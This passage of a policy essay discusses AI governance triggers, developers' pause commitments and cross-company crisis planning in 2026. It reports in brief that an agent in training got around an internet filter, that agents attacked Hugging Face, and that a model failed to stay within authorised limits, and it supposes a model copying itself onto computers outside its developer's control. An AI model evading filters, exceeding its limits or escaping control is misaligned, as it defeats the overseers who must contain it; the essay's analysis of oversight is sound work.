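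These measures also need practice. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations could run without it for one day a month. The staff would keep their skills, and managers would find out whether they could switch the system off. None of this would help much against a harm that is both sudden and irreversible, such as the release of a deadly new virus, so people have to rely on preventing harms like that.

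### Whether triggers should work automatically

Policymakers rarely have good evidence when they most need it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in weak or badly designed rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. Unlike in Collingridge's dilemma, policymakers here don't know which remedies work, as well as not knowing the harms.

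One response is an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises that if a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous ability, the developer will put certain safeguards in place or stop until it has them. People can agree to such a promise even if they disagree about when, or whether, a model will reach that level. Xavier proposes that public institutions use similar triggers that automatically impose responses such as stricter access controls or suspension.

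Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to remain difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is difficult to choose in advance, experts disagree about what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate.

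They recommend triggers that prompt a reassessment instead. For example, planners who expect AI to develop slowly should reconsider if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Different policies need different triggers. A model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern as soon as it exists, so security rules should depend on what models can do. Help for workers can depend more on measured job losses, provided governments have set up the programmes beforehand.

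The danger of a reassessment is that the people who carry it out may want to continue. OpenAI's managers released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite a warning from expert testers. A reasonable compromise is to make a short pause automatic and have named people decide whether to extend it, with a requirement to publish their reasons. The false-alarm calculation supports this, since a brief pause does little harm when an alarm is wrong and gives people time to find out whether it is right.

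### What happened to developers' commitments in 2026

By early 2026 the leading developers all had if-then policies, though Anthropic was about to weaken its own. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes these policies as containing firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacked the required safeguards.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Competition prompted this change, not new evidence that the models were safe. Mengesha notes that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them. A serious argument for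 the change is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. But leading developers are often close together, so a pledge to pause only with a clear lead may rarely apply.

OpenAI's handling of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, shows roughly how an if-then commitment should work. The company's policy already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level of risk. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level for Astra's cyber abilities. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

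On 18 August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. The title of Axios's report, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), suggests that the existing rules did not fully cover such a case. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run resumed on 28 August. The company declared Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

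A second pause came that same month. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer, so the exact trigger was unclear even afterwards. OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

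OpenAI decided on both of the larger pauses after incidents, rather than following a published trigger. This suggests that developers will sometimes pause without a binding promise, but may wait until something has gone wrong. The conditions for resuming were even vaguer. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily check a company's confidence. A better commitment would name the tests a model has to pass and who will judge the results.

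### Plans that involve more than one company

A pause at one company does little about a danger that its competitors share. Mengesha finds that developers' policies contain triggers for their own actions but no joint plans for responding to a crisis. If a model copied itself onto rented computers outside its developer's control, the developer, the cloud company and the government might each wait for another to act, or shut down different things without telling anyone. Mengesha warns that they would have the most important conversations for the first time during the crisis.

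Other dangerous fields prepare for this. Countries have to report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators use a common scale to describe how serious an accident is. Mengesha proposes similar preparation for AI, using a registry of response plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority could then check the plans for gaps and contradictions. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

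Experiments on cooperation give the idea some support. In games where players must contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster, contributions collapse if nobody knows exactly how much is enough. Mengesha thinks AI companies face a similar problem, because they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and cannot see how the others would respond. A registry would help them see each other's planned responses. But companies have reasons to resist it, since a published plan limits their freedom and shows competitors what they would sacrifice. Triggers that cause too many false alarms would also lose credibility and create pressure to relax them.

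In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow down together. He wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, and called for independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. At the end of the month, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it had no legal force.

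By December, Amodei had proposed legislation, and OpenAI had suggested measuring the field's pace by how well base models predict text. METR's November estimate for Anthropic gave no sign that development had slowed. OpenAI's measure could serve as a signpost, but it would become a trigger only if developers or governments agreed on the value at which they would slow down, what each would then do, and who would decide when to speed up again.
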